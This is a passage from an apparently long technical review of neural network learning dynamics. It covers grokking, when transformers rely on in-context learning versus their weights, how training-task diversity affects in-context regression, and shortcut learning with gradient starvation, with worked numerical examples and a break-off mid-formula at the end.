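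There is a best dataset size only when speed is measured in training steps. Each step used 160 examples, so the limit of 50,000 steps allowed 1,600 passes over a dataset of 5,000 examples but only 80 over one of 100,000. Larger datasets were faster in terms of passes over the data, which removes the apparent conflict with Kataria's results, where every step was a full pass.

So and colleagues also measured memorization directly by adding four random binary digits to each answer. The rule couldn't predict these digits, so the network had to store them. With large datasets, the network learned the table of 36 scores before it memorized the four digits, and memorizing them took longer as the dataset grew. With smaller datasets, both took about as long, and the network generalized poorly. Soon after generalization began, accuracy on the training tables was roughly the sum of accuracy on new tables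 and accuracy on the random digits. This suggests learning the rule and storing answers both contributed at this stage, so a network doesn't have to finish memorizing before it starts to generalize.

Part of the slowdown may occur because small samples contain chance imbalances that help a network learn, and these fade as the sample grows. To study this, So and colleagues used Rule 90, which updates a row of black and white cells. A cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. If black and white are equally common, knowing only the left neighbour doesn't help predict the result, so a network can't make progress by learning about one neighbour at a time. In a small sample, chance imbalances make a single neighbour slightly useful for predicting the result.

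Deliberate imbalances had the same effect. In some training sets, every starting row had 13 to 15 black cells out of 20. With 14 black cells, a cell turns black 32% of the time if its left neighbour is black and 74% of the time if that neighbour is white. At the larger dataset sizes, networks trained on such rows learned the rule in far fewer steps, even though the test rows were evenly mixed. A correlation that fails elsewhere can therefore help a network find the general rule, as long as the network keeps learning beyond it. This explanation for the slowdown in the letter-string task remains unconfirmed because So and colleagues haven't measured comparable signals there.

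### Learning the rule from too little data

A network can also learn a general algorithm from less data than it would ordinarily need if another network that has already grokked a related task teaches it. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a network on addition or subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked, then used it to teach a second network the same operation modulo 107. The student learned from its own training examples and from the teacher's output probabilities, a method called distillation. With 20% of the table, students generalized quickly, while networks without a teacher had not generalized after 30,000 steps.

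Singh and colleagues describe 25% of the table as the critical size, below which networks can't generalize without help. This differs from the critical size in the theory of circuit efficiency. Twenty percent of the table modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples, and some of Varma's networks generalized fully from 2,050 or fewer on a slightly larger table, after millions of passes. Networks without a teacher may therefore have had enough data to favour the general algorithm but too little time to find it. If so, the teacher mainly helped networks find the algorithm faster.

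The students generalized even without weight decay, and their weight norms rose as they did. This is evidence against the idea that grokking requires shrinking weights. It doesn't refute the circuit efficiency explanation, which concerns how much output a circuit produces relative to the size of its weights. If the outputs grow too, the total weight norm can rise while the network moves to a more efficient circuit.

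### More of one task

Grokking experiments mostly vary how much of one table the network trains on. The training cells are a random sample, so they soon include counterexamples to simple shortcuts, such as the sums that wrap around in the seven-number table. The network can then either learn the rule or memorize the answers, and memorizing requires larger weights with each new example.

As long as the training data contains no counterexamples, a shortcut fits each new example without any change, just as the general algorithm does. Unlike memorization, it doesn't need larger weights as the dataset grows, so there may be no critical dataset size at which training abandons it. Varma and colleagues say their explanation relies on there being no intermediate circuits between the memorizing and general ones, but a shortcut is such a circuit.

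Most of these experiments also keep the rule the same throughout training, so a network can succeed by building that one rule into its weights. Singh and colleagues used two tasks, addition or subtraction with two different moduli. A network trained on both at once failed to generalize if the data for either task fell below the usual threshold, so plentiful data for one modulus didn't make up for scarce data for the other. When a network that had learned one modulus then trained on the other without distillation, it learned the new task quickly but immediately forgot the old one. With only two tasks, storing a separate rule for each is easy, so these experiments can't show how many tasks it would take before a shared procedure needed less weight than separate rules.

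## When does a transformer use its context instead of its weights?

When the rule changes during training, a network can keep updating its weights or work out the current rule from examples in its prompt. Plasticity theory predicts that it will rely on its weights when conditions are stable, and on its context when conditions change but cues are reliable. Ku and colleagues tested this prediction by varying stability and cue reliability separately on two tasks.

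### Sine waves and characters

Both tasks used a four-layer transformer and 50,000 training steps. Each step represented one moment in a changing environment, so all 128 sequences in a batch followed the same rule.

In the first task, the rule was a sine wave, A · sin(x + φ). The prompt gave ten points on the wave, and the network had to predict its value at another position. Adding random noise to the ten points made the cues less reliable. A number α set the stability, by fixing how much of the old wave carried over to the next step:

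new (A, φ) = α · old (A, φ) + (1 − α) · random (A, φ)

At α = 0 every step had a fresh wave, and at α = 1 the wave never changed.

The second task used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each character had a label of 0 or 1. The prompt showed two labelled characters, followed by an image of one of them without its label. The network could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training. Cue reliability was the probability that a label in the prompt was correct, and it ranged from 50% to 100%. Stability was the probability that a character kept its label from one step to the next, rescaled so that α = 0 means the label is random at every step and α = 1 means it never changes.

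To see which strategy a network used, the researchers gave it a noise-free prompt that followed a new rule. They compared its output with the answer implied by the prompt and with the answer under the current training rule:

context preference = (error against the training rule) / (sum of both errors)

Suppose the rule in the prompt gives 0.8, the training rule gives −0.2, and the network outputs 0.6. The squared error is 0.04 under the prompt's rule and 0.64 under the training rule, so the score is 0.64/(0.04 + 0.64), or 0.94. A score of 1 means complete reliance on context, and 0 means complete reliance on weights. The score doesn't measure accuracy, since an output of 0.3 would score 0.5 despite being wrong under both rules.

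Ku and colleagues tried 132 combinations of stability and reliability on each task, plus nine settings for a further test described below. They trained three networks per setting, for a total of 819 training runs.

### Stable tasks favour weights

The results largely followed the theory. On the sine waves, context preference fell as stability rose, dropping sharply as α approached 1. More reliable cues raised context preference, mainly at low and moderate stability. When the wave hardly ever changed, networks relied on their weights no matter how clear the prompt was.

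However, the sine-wave task doesn't isolate the speed of change. Each new wave is partly an average of earlier ones, so a higher α also makes the waves more alike. Over a long run at α = 0.9, heights and shifts vary only 23% as much as at α = 0. A network can then do fairly well by storing one typical wave, even if it never keeps up with the changes.

The character task avoids this problem because each label is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every level of stability below 1. In this task, cue reliability largely determined the outcome up to an α of about 0.95, and context preference collapsed only near complete stability. A rough calculation suggests why. If all characters come up equally often, the network labels each of the 1,623 characters about once every 13 steps. The table shows how much practice it gets before a label changes.

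| Stability α | Average steps before a label changes | Practice per label, 1,623 characters | Practice per label, 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 3 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 16 | 256 |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 158 | 2,560 |

At α = 0.95, a label looks stable from one step to the next, but it changes after the network has trained on it about three times, so memorizing it helps little.

### The exception with perfect cues

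When every label in the prompt was correct, networks kept using the prompt even if the labels never changed, although most models of plasticity predict the opposite.

Under the break-even rule, a stored label that never changes is right 100% of the time, while a flexible response earns r − c, where r is the cue's reliability and c is the maintenance penalty. If cues are 95% reliable, the stored label does better even when c is zero. If cues are perfect, the two strategies tie when c is zero, and the stored label does better when c is any larger. The exception therefore appeared with perfect cues, the only case where the rule predicts a tie when c is zero. Gradient descent is also unlikely to break such a tie, because almost no gradient remains to drive memorization once copying brings the loss close to zero.

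Ku and colleagues suggest that which strategy the network uses then depends on how hard each is to learn. Memorizing 1,623 labels may take too long for the network to start doing it when copying already works. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the possibility that a strategy is very easy to maintain once learned, and both could be true.

### What it costs to learn each strategy

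To compare acquisition costs, Ku and colleagues used prequential codelength, the total prediction loss that a network accumulates while it learns. The network predicts each answer before training on it, and the loss on that prediction goes into the total:

codelength = −Σ log P(answer t | input t, weights after example t − 1)

A low total requires both fast learning and accurate predictions afterwards. Suppose that guessing a label adds 1 bit to the total. Copying takes 500 examples to learn and then adds 0.1 bits per example because some cues are wrong, while memorizing takes 2,000 examples to learn and then adds nothing. These invented figures give the following totals.

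| Examples seen | Copying, bits | Memorizing, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,450 | 2,000 |
| 15,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,450 | 2,000 |

A network that can either copy from its context or memorize in its weights would tend to copy first and memorize later, because copying is easier to learn but memorizing is better in the long run.

For the characters, using context was easier to learn than memorizing, but for the waves, storing a single wave was easier than learning to infer any wave from ten points. In both tasks, networks adopted the easier strategy first. On the characters, with unchanging labels and imperfect cues, they relied on the prompt early in training and on their weights later, much as genetic assimilation replaces a plastic trait with a fixed one. On sine waves with α = 0.8, they relied more on their weights at first and increasingly on the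 prompt later.

Ku and colleagues then made memorizing easier by cutting the number of characters in steps from 1,623 to 100, while keeping α at 0.999 and cue reliability at 95%. With 100 characters, the order reversed, with networks using their weights first and gradually shifting to the prompt. This is good evidence that the difficulty of learning each strategy determines which one comes first.

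The test is weaker evidence about why context use rose later. The learning rate fell throughout most of training, so late in a run the networks could no longer update a stored label quickly after it changed. That would make the prompt more useful towards the end, however hard it was to learn to use. Repeating the test with a constant learning rate would show how much this matters.

### Bursty data and rare classes

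Earlier experiments found similar effects without using evolutionary theory. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) also used Omniglot, but gave each character its own permanent label. Each sequence contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled image, so the network could copy the label. In the other sequences, the images were chosen at random and the labelled ones usually didn't help.

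A larger share of bursty sequences increased context use and reduced memorization. In plasticity theory's terms, it made a cue available more often. Giving each character several possible labels, with one used consistently within each prompt, also increased context use, as the theory predicts when labels are less stable. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, probably because it made memorizing harder. Using 20 different drawings of each character instead of one also increased context use. The researchers had not expected this, since varied drawings also make it harder to match the final image to one in the prompt, but the variation hindered memorization more than matching.

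In most of these experiments, networks learned one strategy at the expense of the other, but they learned both when some characters were far more common than others. The frequency of each of the 1,600 characters was inversely proportional to its rank, so the most common appeared 1,600 times as often as the rarest. Networks memorized the common characters and used the prompt for characters they had not seen in training. Word frequencies in many languages are about as skewed, which may help explain why language models both remember facts and adapt to their prompts.

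The network's design also mattered. Recurrent networks, which are older and read a sequence one item at a time, failed to learn from context on the same data. People are more like transformers in this respect. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, taught a rule to 530 people and to transformers, and found that both responded very similarly to changes in how diverse and redundant the examples were.

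### Context use that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million. Every sequence was bursty and every label in the prompt was correct, so the model could solve the whole training task by copying labels from the prompt. The model's use of context nevertheless rose and then faded, while the training loss continued to fall.

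This conflicts with the exception Ku and colleagues found under perfect cues and complete stability. This may be because their runs lasted only 50,000 steps, and context use might have faded with more training. The tasks also differed, since theirs had only two labels.

Singh and colleagues (2023) suspected that networks stop using context because they can't read the prompt perfectly. The label in the prompt is always right, but to find it the network has to match two different drawings of a character. Attention, the mechanism that retrieves items from the prompt, usually gives a little weight to the wrong ones. If copying gives the right answer a probability of 99% and a stored label gives it 99.9%, the stored label has the lower loss. If so, r in the break-even rule would have to measure how accurately the network responds to the cue, not just how accurate the cue is.

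A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) made the matching image in the prompt identical to the final image. Context use then persisted in a two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one.

In the 2023 experiments, moderate weight decay stopped the fading for as long as training lasted, and memorization faded instead. This suggests that copying needs smaller weights than storing labels, just as the general algorithm needs smaller weights than memorization in grokking when there is enough data. Applying weight decay to the layers that process images, or to those thought to store facts, helped, but applying it only to the attention layers didn't. Greater width also slowed the fading, which suggests that copying and memorization compete for space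 inside the network. Greater depth had no consistent effect.

Singh and colleagues (2025) found that the strategy that replaces copying relies on both memorization and the prompt. Their networks had learned which label belonged to a character, but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Accuracy reached 98.7% when the right label stood next to the wrong image, but was barely better than chance when the label was missing.

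This hybrid strategy and copying shared most of the network's second layer, and the switch between them happened in the first. Sharing also made copying easier to learn. Networks trained on data where only copying worked learned slowly, but they learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid strategy. How hard one strategy is to learn can therefore depend on another, although a simple comparison of codelengths might suggest that they are independent.

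Fading may not require two competing mechanisms, because the general solution may be a partly learned version of the memorizing one. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel machines, which combine fixed features and can't develop new circuits. The machines had to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, and were trained on 16 rules. The best strategy on the training data was to work out which of the 16 fitted the prompt. As the amount of data grew, the machines learned the simpler parts of this strategy first. Those parts alone came close to ordinary regression, which works for any linear rule. The error on new rules therefore fell, then rose again as the machines learned the details of the 16 training rules.

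A network's architecture can also affect how much it relies on context rather than weights. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, reproduced the fading of context use in an ordinary 12-layer network. They compared it with a network that applied the same four layers three times, and with one that started with four layers and grew to 12 by copying them. Both retained more of their context use and memorized fewer labels than the ordinary network. But the grown network ended up much like an ordinary four-layer one, so its advantage may have come from starting shallow rather than from copying layers.

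### Erasing weights

If stable weights encourage memorization, erasing some of them should encourage context use. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, tested this on embeddings, the weights that store what a model has learned about each word. They first examined BERT-type language models at various stages of training. They replaced the noun and the adjective in sentences such as "The dog is happy" with random embeddings, so that only the structure of the sentence revealed which was which. Early in training, the models' internal representations distinguished the two, but by the end accuracy had fallen to chance because the models had lost the ability to handle unfamiliar words.

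The researchers also trained smaller models on an artificial version of this task, resetting all the embeddings every 1,000 steps. Chen and colleagues had developed this method, called active forgetting, to help models learn new languages. The models learned to handle unknown words almost perfectly and kept that ability. They also stopped relying on memory for common words, which is a disadvantage when the context gives little information.

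When the embeddings were reset only during the first part of training, models used memory for common words and context for rare or unknown ones, and kept doing so after the resets stopped. Weight decay, which had preserved copying in the Omniglot experiments, did not preserve this ability.

The resets are like environmental change because they regularly make stored information useless, although the task stays the same. The transformer kept using context afterwards, which suggests that doing so had little downside, at least for words too rare to memorize well.

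Anand and colleagues also tried a milder version on GPT-2, an existing language model. For 2,000 steps of further training, they gave about 10% of the words random embeddings and restored the original embeddings after each step. The model became much better at simple logical arguments containing an unknown term, while ordinary further training left it poor at them.

### Context use and generality

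A network can use its context without having a general algorithm. Suppose it has stored the modulo 7 tables of a + b + k for k = 0, 1 and 2. If its prompt contains 2 + 2 = 5, it can infer that k is 1 and look up the right table. But if the prompt contains 2 + 2 = 0, then k is 3, and the network has no table for that value.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that small transformers use context in two ways. They trained the networks to continue sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Some networks counted which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, a method that works for any chain. Others used the sequence to identify one of the training chains, then applied its stored probabilities. The second method needs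 a shorter sequence to predict well, but fails on unfamiliar chains. With an intermediate number of training chains, networks learned the general method first and later replaced it with the memorizing one, so they still used their context but no longer generalized to new chains.

For similar reasons, *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* describes in-context learning as a mixture of algorithms. A network can use its context without having learned a general algorithm, and vice versa.

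| | Limited to what training contained | Also works beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Stored labels for characters | The "clock" method for modular addition |
| Weights and context | Identifying a memorized Markov chain | Counting transitions in an unfamiliar chain |

A high score on Ku and colleagues' preference test shows only one kind of generality, because in the character task the test used new labels but the same characters as in training. Chan and colleagues also tested their networks on new characters, and accuracy was only slightly lower than on familiar ones. The BERT-type models did worse on a harder version of that test, which used words with random embeddings. By the end of training, they could no longer use sentence structure to classify those words.

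## How many tasks must training contain, and how different must they be?

A network is more likely to solve new tasks from its prompt if it was trained on many tasks that differed widely. Researchers usually study the effect of task diversity with linear regression, where they can calculate the best possible predictions and compare the network's output with them.

### Two ideal predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, designed an experiment that many later studies have followed. Each task is a list w of d numbers that turns d inputs x into one output:

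y = w · x + noise

Here w · x means multiplying each input in x by its matching number in w and adding the results. The researchers trained the transformer only on K tasks, which they drew at random before training. Each training sequence contained 16 new examples of one task, and the transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. The researchers then tested it on new tasks from the same random source.

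Two ideal predictors serve as a comparison. The memorizing predictor stores the K training tasks and assumes that the prompt comes from one of them. Its estimate of w is an average of the stored tasks, in which the ones that fit the prompt best count most:

ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_K w_K, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No other predictor has a lower average error on the training tasks.

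The generalizing predictor uses ridge regression, which fits the examples directly and shrinks the result slightly towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. No other predictor has a lower average error over the family of tasks. When each input is a single number, the formula is the sum of x times y, divided by σ² plus the sum of x².

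Suppose each task is a single slope, the stored slopes are 0.5 and 2, and σ² is 0.25. The prompt gives the outputs for x = 1 and x = 2, and the noise happens to be zero.

| True slope | Examples in the prompt | Memorizing estimate | Generalizing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (stored) | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| 1.2 (new) | 2 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| 1.2 (new) | 20 (the same two, ten times each) | 0.50 | 1.19 |

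The memorizing predictor does better on the stored task. On the new task, extra examples make its predictions worse, because they lead it to put more weight on the closest stored slope.

### Thresholds in the number of tasks

With eight inputs and up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues behaved like the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, they gradually came to resemble ridge regression. To look for a sharper change, the researchers kept the tasks the same and trained on more sequences from each. This favoured memorizing up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above the threshold, it made the networks more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

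A network trained on 32,768 tasks still saw about 3,900 sequences from each, so too little repetition doesn't explain this. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. It was lower in a smaller network, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay also lowered it, but made the networks' predictions worse.

A theory by Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, puts the transition at K = d, where there are as many tasks as inputs. It describes a simplified transformer layer whose behaviour they could calculate. With long prompts, plentiful training data and no noise, the extra error on new tasks, compared with training tasks, is

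1 − K/d if K is less than d, and 0 if K is greater than d

on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. Each task is a direction in a space of d dimensions, and K tasks cover at most K dimensions. The extra error equals the share of a random new task that lies outside them. With 100 inputs and 60 tasks, for example, that share is 40%. A pure memorizer would need a number of tasks that grows exponentially with d, because it would have to store a task close to every possible one.

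For eight inputs, this theory predicts a transition at eight tasks, about 2,000 times fewer than Raventós and colleagues found. The simplified layer multiplies a summary of the prompt by one fixed matrix, so it can learn which directions tasks use but can't store individual tasks. An ordinary transformer can store them, so it may keep memorizing with many more tasks. Lu and colleagues did find a transition near or below K = d in ordinary transformers, but their models were small and trained on only 4,000 to 64,000 sequences, compared with at least 128 million in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues. In both studies, the number of tasks needed grew roughly in proportion to d.

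### Better fit against greater complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why a network moves between the two predictors. They use rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that treats behaviour as the best response to a problem under given limits. In their model, the network's output is a weighted mix:

output = p · (memorizing prediction) + (1 − p) · (generalizing prediction)

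The weight p depends on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps. ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing the code and data it needs. The memorizing predictor needs more data as K grows, but the generalizing one doesn't. The researchers fitted α, γ and β to the networks' outputs. The exponent β determines how strongly complexity counts.

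Suppose γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so the evidence for memorizing grows with the square root of N. In the invented example below, ΔC grows with K, while ΔL shrinks because a larger set of stored tasks covers the whole family better, which makes the two predictors more alike. A positive value in the last two columns favours memorizing.

| Tasks K | ΔL | ΔC | log(p / (1 − p)) after 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
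|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 190 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 50 | −40 | 50 |
| 500 | 0.05 | 250 | −245 | −200 |

After 10,000 steps, raising the number of tasks, K, from 20 to 100 shifts the balance from memorizing to generalizing. Longer training shifts it back, because the evidence for memorizing keeps growing while the complexity penalty stays the same. With 100 tasks, the switch back to memorizing comes at 250,000 steps and is quick, with p rising from 27% at 240,000 steps to 73% at 260,000. With five times as many tasks, the switch comes a hundred times later, at 25 million steps.

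This reverses the order seen in grokking, where memorizing comes first. In noisy regression, unlike in modular addition, memorizing can give better answers on the training tasks than the general algorithm does, because the memorizing predictor needs fewer examples to identify which task it has been given. The same advantage may contribute to why in-context learning fades in long training runs.

The formula closely matched the behaviour of transformers on regression, classification and predicting the next ball drawn from one of K urns. For regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in their outputs. Networks with wider layers memorized more, which the formula captured with a weaker complexity penalty. But a good fit doesn't prove that training weighs complexity this way. Compressed file size is only a rough guide to how hard a solution is to build into a transformer, and the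 researchers fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks.

Two theoretical studies also found that the effect of long training depends on the number of training tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rises during training if there are few training tasks, but falls steadily if there are many. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reports that, above a threshold number of tasks, the model learns a general solution first. It keeps this solution longer when there are more tasks, but eventually switches to a specialized one.

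Researchers disagree about whether memorizing always wins eventually. Raventós and colleagues found that models above their threshold did not return to memorizing, even after two million steps. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that models drifted slowly towards memorizing even when K was high. By their formula, the drift stops only when the two predictors give practically the same answers. The regression runs by Raventós and colleagues may have been too short to show this drift.

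### Two critical numbers and their causes

Gibson and colleagues looked for the causes of these transitions inside two-layer transformers trained on ten-state Markov chains. They found two critical values for the number of chains.

| Chains in training | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | To memorize the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | The general method first, then to memorize |
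| More than about 7,000 | The general method, apparently for good |

The researchers could tell the methods apart by where the attention layers retrieved information from. In the general method, the first layer attends to the preceding state, and the second attends to the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. In the memorizing method, the second layer instead averages information from the whole sequence into a "task vector", which identifies the chain. When the researchers copied this vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network's predictions matched the chain the vector came from.

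The lower critical number results from a race between learning a general circuit and memorizing. The general circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorizing takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and therefore receives more of the gradient, which increases its lead. With 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random seeds either formed the general circuit early or had not formed it after 50,000 steps. Interventions that changed the speed of learning are strong evidence for the race. Slowing the general circuit's learning roughly doubled the critical number, and speeding up memorization, by telling the network which chain it was processing, raised it about tenfold.

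The upper critical number is extrapolated and seems to reflect the networks' limited capacity. The researchers measured how long networks kept the general method before memorizing gave a lower loss. With K chains, this time was roughly proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², which would make it infinite at 7,000 chains. A second estimate, based on the share of chains that networks had memorized, was about 5,000. In a simplified model, removing one layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions cut the critical number by a factor of ten.

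The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found resembles the upper number more than the lower one, because further training no longer leads to memorizing above the threshold or above the upper number. The threshold also rose with network size, at least among small networks, as a capacity limit would.

Even with a task vector, the simplified model predicted new chains well when it was trained on enough chains and the vector had at least about 100 numbers, one for each possible transition between ten states. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) shows that if the predictions for new tasks vary in more dimensions than the stored task vectors span, the network has to represent them partly outside the space of those vectors.

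### Number and spread

A thousand nearly identical tasks may teach a network less than a hundred very different ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) separated the number of tasks from how different they were. They represented each task as a vector w of length 1, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere, and trained transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole. An angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it.

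With angles below about 120°, the networks performed well only on the part of the sphere used in training. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even at the opposite pole, which was up to 60° from the nearest training task. The threshold was about the same with different numbers of inputs, including three and ten, and with two, three or ten layers. It rose to about 135° when the outputs were noisy or the task was classification.

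However, a 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere's surface with three inputs and about 94% with ten. The experiment therefore shows that networks can fill a gap in a broad range of tasks, but it doesn't show that they can generalize fully from a narrow range. Even so, the best predictor for the training tasks could not fill this gap, because it would always choose a task inside the cap.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, using 12 cap angles and between 4 and 2,048 tasks. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. When the cap was wide, this was probably because the tasks were too sparse. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded on new tasks inside it but failed outside it. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded everywhere.

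Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, analysed spread in a simplified transformer. In their theory, if some training tasks use only inputs 1 and 2, and others use only inputs 2 and 3, the network can also solve tasks that combine inputs 1 and 3, but not tasks that depend on input 4. Training contained no tasks that combined inputs 1 and 3. This fits an experiment by Hill and colleagues, cited by Goddard and colleagues, in which transformers failed on tasks perpendicular to those in training. But the theory can't fully explain the 120° threshold, because even a narrow cap contains tasks that together span every dimension.

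Varied tasks can also speed up learning. Kwon and colleagues trained a GPT-2-type transformer on three kinds of regression together, and its loss fell sooner than when they trained it on any one kind alone. In their theory, the network first learns what the tasks share, which takes most of the time, and then quickly learns what is specific to each. This speed-up requires the tasks to have something in common.

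A wider spread can reduce accuracy on familiar tasks. With short prompts, networks trained on a cap of up to about 90° beat ordinary least squares, a standard general method, on tasks inside the cap. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) similarly reports that including unusual tasks more often in training improved performance on tasks far from the typical ones but reduced it on tasks like those in training.

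### Matching training tasks to later tasks

The best training tasks therefore depend on which tasks the network will face later. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of Lu and colleagues to tasks that vary more in some directions than in others. For example, the first input might have a large effect in most tasks and the last input hardly any. The paper derives a measure of how well the important directions in the test tasks match those in training. For an ordinary two-layer transformer, this measure ranked sets of test tasks by error almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

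Adding training tasks reduces the error when training and test tasks match well, but can increase it when the test tasks depend mainly on directions that hardly vary in training. A likely reason is that the network learns more accurately how little those directions matter in training, and so gives them too little weight in the test.

Test error can be lower when the training tasks are distributed slightly differently from the test tasks. In one calculation, the variance of the test tasks in direction i was proportional to 1/i^0.9, so the tenth direction had about 13% of the variance of the first. When there were few training tasks relative to the number of inputs, a somewhat steeper decline in training gave a lower test error. An exponent of 1.4, for example, would reduce the tenth direction's share to 4%. With the steeper decline, the network learned a few important directions well instead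 of many poorly. Too steep a decline increased the error, and the advantage faded once training contained enough tasks to reveal the weaker directions.

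## How many counterexamples does it take to remove a shortcut?

Training on many widely spread tasks does not remove a shortcut that gives the right answer on all of them. Training data can favor the intended rule over the shortcut only if it includes counterexamples, which are cases where the two give different answers. The number needed depends largely on how much harder the rule is to learn than the shortcut.

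*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes several shortcuts in image recognition. Most cows in training photographs stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it fails to recognize a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, and to predict pneumonia based on how common it was there.

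A language model can keep using a shortcut even when 10% of the training examples the shortcut applies to are counterexamples. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the language model BERT that had to judge whether one sentence implies another. It accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because every word of the second sentence appears in the first. This word-overlap rule gave the wrong answer for 10% of the training examples it applied to. BERT had the information it needed to do better, since researchers could determine who did what to whom from its internal representations with over 90% accuracy.

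### Why gradient descent keeps shortcuts

Neural networks have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple functions before complex ones. A shortcut is often simpler than the intended rule, so the network learns it first. After that, little gradient may remain for learning anything else. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in a case where common features slowed the learning of rarer ones.

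If there are two possible answers, each example pushes the network towards the right one with a strength of 1 minus the probability the network already gives it, so the gradient shrinks as that probability rises. At the start, the network gives each answer 50%, so every example pushes with a strength of 0.5.

Now suppose the network has learned a shortcut that fails on 1% of examples. Using the shortcut alone, it does best by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 99%. Each ordinary example then pushes with a strength of 0.01, and each counterexample with 0.99. The two groups push the shortcut in opposite directions and cancel out, while their pushes toward the general rule add up to an average of only 0.02, or 4% of the initial push.

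| Share of counterexamples | Remaining push towards the general rule, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fades towards zero |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 10% | 36% |

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect in *Gradient Starvation* with two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone could just separate them. The network now ignored the vertical coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

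Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that strengthening one feature can reduce a network's final response to a weaker one. Their proof covers two interacting features in a very wide network whose internal features hardly change during training, so it may not apply to networks that develop new features. To counter the effect, they replaced weight decay with a penalty on large output scores. This kept the network from becoming very confident based on one feature, and it learned the curved boundary again.

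A shortcut doesn't always keep a network from learning the general rule. In experiments by So and colleagues, chance imbalances helped networks find the rule. Those imbalances predicted the answer poorly, so they left plenty of gradient for further learning.

### A break-even calculation

Gradient starvation explains why learning slows down, but not when the general rule becomes the better solution. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose an answer based on the principle of minimum description length. According to this principle, the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the data, counting both the model itself and the errors it leaves:

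total description = description of the model + N · (average loss per example)

Suppose a shortcut fails on a share α of N training examples. A predictor that uses only the shortcut has an average loss of at least

H(α) = −α · log α − (1 − α) · log(1 − α)

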